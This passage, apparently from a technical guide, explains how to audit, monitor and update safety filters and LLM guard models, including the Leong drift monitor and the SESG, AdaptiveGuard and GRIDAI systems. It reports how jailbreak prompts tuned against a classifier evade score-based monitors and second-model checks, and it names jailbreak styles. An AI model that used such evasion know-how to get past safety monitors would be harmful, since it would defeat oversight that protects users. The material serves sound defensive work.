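If the audit finds 20 harmful emails in the first group and none in the second, the corrected estimate is 20 × 20 = 400 misses a day, compared with a true number of 500 in this example. Without the correction, 20 harmful emails out of 3,000 would give an estimate of almost 6,700. The corrected estimate is typically off by about 240, compared with about 410 for the plain sample.

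The uneven sample gives a less precise estimate of misses among emails that the filter scored as clearly harmless. Even if none of the 2,000 sampled from that group is harmful, the filter could still be missing about 1,470 harmful emails a day there. Those misses could include a cleverly reworded campaign, so the engineer shouldn't take the whole sample from emails near the threshold.

Pinterest has audited its content this way every day for more than a year. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant, so even an item with a score near zero can enter the sample. The score affects only which items the audit examines, and an LLM then judges each of them against the written policy. If the scores become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise, but the reweighting keeps it from drifting up or down. Dobi and colleagues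 report that labelling with an LLM cost less than a tenth as much as human review alone and took about a fifteenth of the time.

### Mistakes by the audit's judge

When harmful items are rare, the judge's false alarms can swamp the estimate. If the true share of harmful items is θ, and the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, then the share it flags is:

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

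The model in the earlier cascade had 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If 500 of the million emails passed each day are harmful, θ is 0.05%, but the model would flag about 1.05% of the sample. The engineer would conclude that the filter misses about 10,500 harmful emails a day, 21 times the true number.

Solving the equation for θ gives a correction:

θ = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

The formula works only if the engineer knows f, the model's false-alarm rate, very precisely. It returns 0.05% with the correct value of 1%, but a negative number if the engineer uses 1.1% instead. For the mailbox filter, it is easier to have a person check every email the model flags in the audit, about 31 a day in a sample of 3,000. That removes most of the false alarms, although the audit still misses the 5% of harmful emails that the model doesn't recognise.

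Pinterest writes its LLM's instructions to keep false positives low, and applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. If the measured share suddenly jumps, the company relabels the same items and sends those that most influence the estimate to policy experts. Meta acknowledges that its human labellers also make mistakes.

### How often to update

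Suppose a filter's coverage falls by the same proportion every day, so that after t days it is e^(−λt) times its starting value. The average over an update interval of T days is the area under this curve divided by T:

mean coverage = (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

A λ of 0.01 means that the filter loses about 1% of its remaining coverage each day. The table gives the mean as a share of the coverage right after an update:

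| Loss per day | Weekly updates | Updates every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| 1% | 96.6% | 86.4% |
| 5% | 84.4% | 51.8% |

If a fresh filter catches 90% of 10,000 harmful emails a day and loses 1% of its coverage daily, weekly updates would catch about 900 more emails a day than monthly ones. At a loss of 0.1% a day, the difference would be about 100, and the extra updates might not be worth the work or the risk of a faulty release. The average loss is about half the loss at the end of the interval, as long as the daily loss rate multiplied by the number of days between updates is small.

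The formula is unreliable when coverage falls in sudden steps, as it often does in measurements. An engineer who estimated λ during a quiet period would choose too long an interval. If the campaign described earlier, which sends 30% of the phishing emails, changes its template on a random day, the filter misses the new version for an average of 3.5 days with weekly updates and 15 days with monthly ones. A 1% audit could find the change on the first day because it would include about 30 of the 3,000 emails the campaign sends that day.

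The formula also assumes that every update restores full coverage and that λ does not depend on how often the engineer updates the filter. Attackers who watch for blocked messages may change their emails after each update, and more frequent updates would then speed up the decay. A fixed schedule is therefore best treated as a minimum, with extra updates whenever there is evidence of a new threat.

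### Watching for a change in the scores

The filter's own scores can provide evidence that its inputs have shifted, and they need no labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that compares a safety classifier's last 100 or 200 scores with a reference set. For every possible score, the monitor compares the share of recent prompts that scored below it with the share in the reference set, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference exceeds a threshold. If 98% of reference prompts scored below 0.5 but only 70% of recent ones did, the largest difference would be at least 28 percentage points.

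Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, such as paraphrased or multilingual prompts. The monitor raised a valid alarm in 86.8% of them. With a window of 100 scores, it took about 40 prompts on average to raise one. It failed the other tests because of false alarms, either before the change or on a matching stream that didn't change.

These changes were much larger than most that a filter would encounter. Each test used 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. When Leong simulated a steady trickle of attacks, the monitor detected them at least 80% of the time only when they made up about 20% of traffic. A method that adds up small deviations over a longer period could detect attacks at 4% of traffic, after about 930 prompts. Phishing at one email in 1,000 would be far below either level.

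Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused false alarms. The monitor's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from a mixture of sources, including fiction and code. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture brought it down to 2.6%. The more sensitive method gave contradictory results on mixed traffic, with constant false alarms in one run and almost no increase in another.

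The monitor does worst against attackers who have tuned their text to fool the classifier, because their attacks get the same low scores as harmless prompts. When Leong tested this, the classifier's own monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

A second model can help, since text tuned to fool one classifier may not fool another. Leong tested this on 49 harmful prompts that had been tuned to get low scores from one classifier, flagging any prompt that a second classifier scored very differently. Using Llama Guard as the second classifier flagged 37 prompts, using a smaller moderation model flagged 46, and using both flagged 48. Attackers who could also tune their text against the second model did much better. In a separate test on related classifiers, they got 6 of 13 prompts past both.

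In another test, with GPT-4o mini as the main classifier and GPT-4.1 as the check, disagreement between the two flagged only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. The attack text had been tuned against a different classifier, and both models gave the prompts similarly high scores, averaging 0.81 and 0.78. The main classifier would have blocked many of these prompts by itself, so the result doesn't mean that 49 attacks got through. But a low rate of disagreement is no evidence that the filter is catching harmful traffic, because the two models may make the same mistakes, especially if one was trained on the other's outputs.

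Leong also found a fault that could affect any audit that relies on an LLM. With answers limited to 16 tokens, three reasoning models reached the limit before giving a valid score for any of 100 prompts, and the program that read the answers recorded a default score instead. An audit should count such items as unjudged and resend them with a higher limit.

### SESG: a guard model updated in production

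Sangfor updates its 1.7-billion-parameter filter, whose results on new threats appeared earlier, in response to evidence. The company calls its update system Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). Ming and colleagues describe two kinds of event that start an update.

The filter needs updating for two kinds of threat. The first is a new jailbreak technique, which Sangfor's security team looks for in customer feedback, its own test attacks, research papers and online forums. The second is a harmful subject that the filter was not trained to detect, such as help with gambling. Customers report most of these, but SESG also searches for them. It measures how far each conversation is in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data. It keeps conversations that are farther away than 99% of the training examples are from one another, then groups similar ones. The security team reviews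 a group only if it has at least 30 conversations. For either kind of threat, a person must confirm it and supply a description with at least 30 examples.

Larger language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a jailbreak technique, they work out its rewriting rules and apply them to plain requests of both kinds, so the unusual style alone doesn't indicate harm. For a new subject, the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. In the round on dangerous safety advice, one harmful example is advice to turn on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart is advice to open the windows, leave and call for help.

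After another model has checked the labels, the current filter judges each example eight times. SESG keeps every example the filter gets wrong at least once or judges with low confidence. It also keeps some easy ones, especially those with the label the filter already handles better. In the gambling round, training on the 2,740 selected examples gave an F1 score of 98.6, compared with 97.3 for all 4,000 and 90.1 for only the difficult ones. The original filter had mostly missed harmful gambling requests, so most of the difficult examples were harmful, and training on them alone made the filter flag 8.8% of harmless requests.

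SESG then trains a new filter from the base model, using all the examples it has kept from this and earlier rounds. This preserves what the filter learned about old threats, and the company can discard a bad round without having to undo its effects. The new version's scores decide what happens next:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 of at least 95 on the new threat, and no old threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
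| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new examples |
| Anything else | Further training that penalises missed harm more than false alarms |
| A second failure | The security team takes over |

A typical round takes about 16 hours: 2 for people to confirm the threat and prepare the examples, 5 to generate the data, 3 to check and select it, and 6 to train. The further training adds 8 hours, and two of the six published rounds needed it. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. If an attack gets 1,000 requests a day past the filter, about 670 will get through in 16 hours and 3,750 in 90. Neither figure includes requests that got through before anyone noticed the threat.

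The next table compares the filter that Sangfor released in March 2026 with the version after all six rounds. The last column is for AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues designed to update itself.

| Threat, in order of training | Original filter | After six rounds | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.1 | 18.8 |
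| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.2 | 86.4 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 97.9 | 94.5 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 92.5 |

The final filter's score on every earlier threat stayed within a point of its score right after learning that threat. Its scores rose slightly on five of six general safety tests and fell by 0.2 points on the other. The result for injuries is the least certain, because that test had only 128 harmful and 56 harmless cases.

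In the role-play round, the further training raised the score on role-play from 93.5 to 98.4 but lowered the score on mathematical symbols, which the filter had not yet been trained on, from 73.2 to 68.7. Training on known threats may make a filter slightly worse at recognising unknown ones, though a single case is weak evidence.

Between April and June 2026, SESG handled 14 of 15 new threats without the security team having to take over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. The models that write SESG's examples are weak in such languages, so both attempts failed. SESG also works only on single requests and single exchanges, so it would not learn from an attack spread over a long conversation. Ming and colleagues keep the human confirmation step because it makes it harder for attackers to feed misleading examples into the training data.

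### Threats that look ordinary

AdaptiveGuard updates itself only when a prompt looks unusual. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. If the prompt is farther from both averages than 99% of the training prompts are, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and adjusts a small set of added parameters.

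This worked well in tests by Yang and colleagues. The system detected 95.5% of prompts disguised with ten jailbreak techniques, and typically needed only two updates to reach its best performance on a new technique. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts stayed at about 85, whereas retraining all the parameters lowered it to 80. But every prompt used for the updates was an attack that the system had already flagged as unusual, so the tests left out the attacks it had missed. They also didn't measure what it would learn from an unusual but harmless prompt.

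AdaptiveGuard never learned to detect the two kinds of misinformation among Sangfor's threats. One harmful example asks whether hot pot restaurants in Chongqing have switched to Korean chili paste, "given that" the Chinese city belongs to South Korea. The wording is ordinary, and the harm lies in the false claim. AdaptiveGuard's detector didn't flag such prompts, so the filter wasn't updated. On the other four threats, it flagged 20% to 60% of the training examples. Ming and colleagues also gave it the examples it missed, so its scores on those threats are probably higher than if it had learned only from the ones it flagged.

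SESG's automatic search also depends on distance from the filter's training data, although it compares conversations by meaning and looks for groups of them. It could therefore miss a threat that closely resembles something in that data. A random audit sample avoids this problem as long as the slow detector can recognise the harm, because the sample is as likely to include an ordinary-looking prompt as a strange one.

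A later check can also find attacks that the filter missed. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that checks both the user's prompt and the chatbot's answer. If the first check passes a prompt but the second catches the harmful answer, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for its list of known attacks. Starting with no stored attacks, the system raised its detection rate from 3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It also searches for published jailbreaks on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, because the feedback can't reveal attacks that get past both checks.

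### Repairing a rule or adding one

When an audit turns up a new variant, the engineer can broaden an existing rule or write another. Adding a rule is safer in the short run because it leaves the old one untouched, but rules for the same attack then pile up. Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *GRIDAI*, built a system that makes this choice for rules that inspect web traffic:

1. It runs the existing rules on the new attack. If one matches, no new rule is necessary.
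2. Otherwise, a language model compares the attack with the existing rules and with a stored sample attack for each.
3. If the model judges the attack to be a variant, it rewrites the matching rule. The new version has to catch both the stored sample and the new attack.
4. If the attack is new, or if repairs keep failing, the model writes a new rule.

The researchers built rules from 75 attacks of 43 types and tested them on 216 others and more than 18,000 harmless samples:

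| | With repair | New rule for every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 27 | 73 |
| Attacks detected | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Duplicate alerts | 12.7% | 66.8% |
| Harmless samples flagged | 0% | 1.4% |

The extra rules didn't improve detection, and they caused all the false alarms. The model chose correctly in 96.9% of the cases that called for repairing a rule, but in only 60.5% of those that called for a new one. The second figure is partly a result of the scoring, which used an expert rule set as the standard. Some of the expert rules for different attacks match the same string, so one rule could cover more than one attack. The expert rules already detected all the attacks used, so the test doesn't show how well the system handles an attack that no expert has seen.

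A repair to the mailbox regex could add the word "confirm" and drop the deadline requirement. The regex would then catch "Please confirm your mailbox by tomorrow evening", but also many genuine account notices. The engineer therefore has to run a repaired rule on the benign collection again, then put it through the same staged release as a new rule.

### Old attacks as regression tests

A *regression test* checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. For a filter, this means running every new version on attacks that earlier versions caught. GRIDAI stores samples for this purpose. Without them, detection fell from 95.4% to 86.6%, and the share of correct decisions to repair a rule fell from 96.9% to 68.8%.

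One sample per rule is very few, however. After a repair, GRIDAI's model either keeps the old sample or replaces it with the new one. After several repairs, the stored sample might be the latest variant, and the system could not check that the rule still catches the first variant. Examples take little storage, so the engineer can keep at least one confirmed example of every variant, along with every harmless item that an earlier version wrongly blocked.

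The comparison should also go back further than the previous version. SESG lets the score on an old threat drop by up to 5 points at each release, so four releases could lower it from 98 to 78 without breaking the rule. Sangfor's scores barely moved, but comparing each release with the best score so far would prevent such a slow decline.

### Retiring rules

Every rule takes memory and processing time, even if the attack it was written for has disappeared. In November 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire old signatures on a large scale for the first time. Its collection had grown continuously since 2002, and the cost of distributing it had become a problem. The developers chose what to remove by checking which signatures had matched anything in their own and their partners' data over a long period.

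The two main signature files were 163 and 62 megabytes in September. Based on the sizes ClamAV (2025) reported after the retirement in December, the larger file shrank by almost half and the smaller one by nearly two thirds. The developers expected the program to need up to 25% less memory.

Attackers could test which old malware now gets through and start using it again. ClamAV's developers therefore still check how often the retired signatures would match in their data, and have promised to restore any that become useful again.

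A mail provider can do the same by running its retired rules on the audit sample, where speed matters less. If an old campaign returns, the rule identifies it and the engineer can put the tested pattern back into use. Retiring a rule is less risky when a broader one has replaced it and catches every stored attack that the old one caught.
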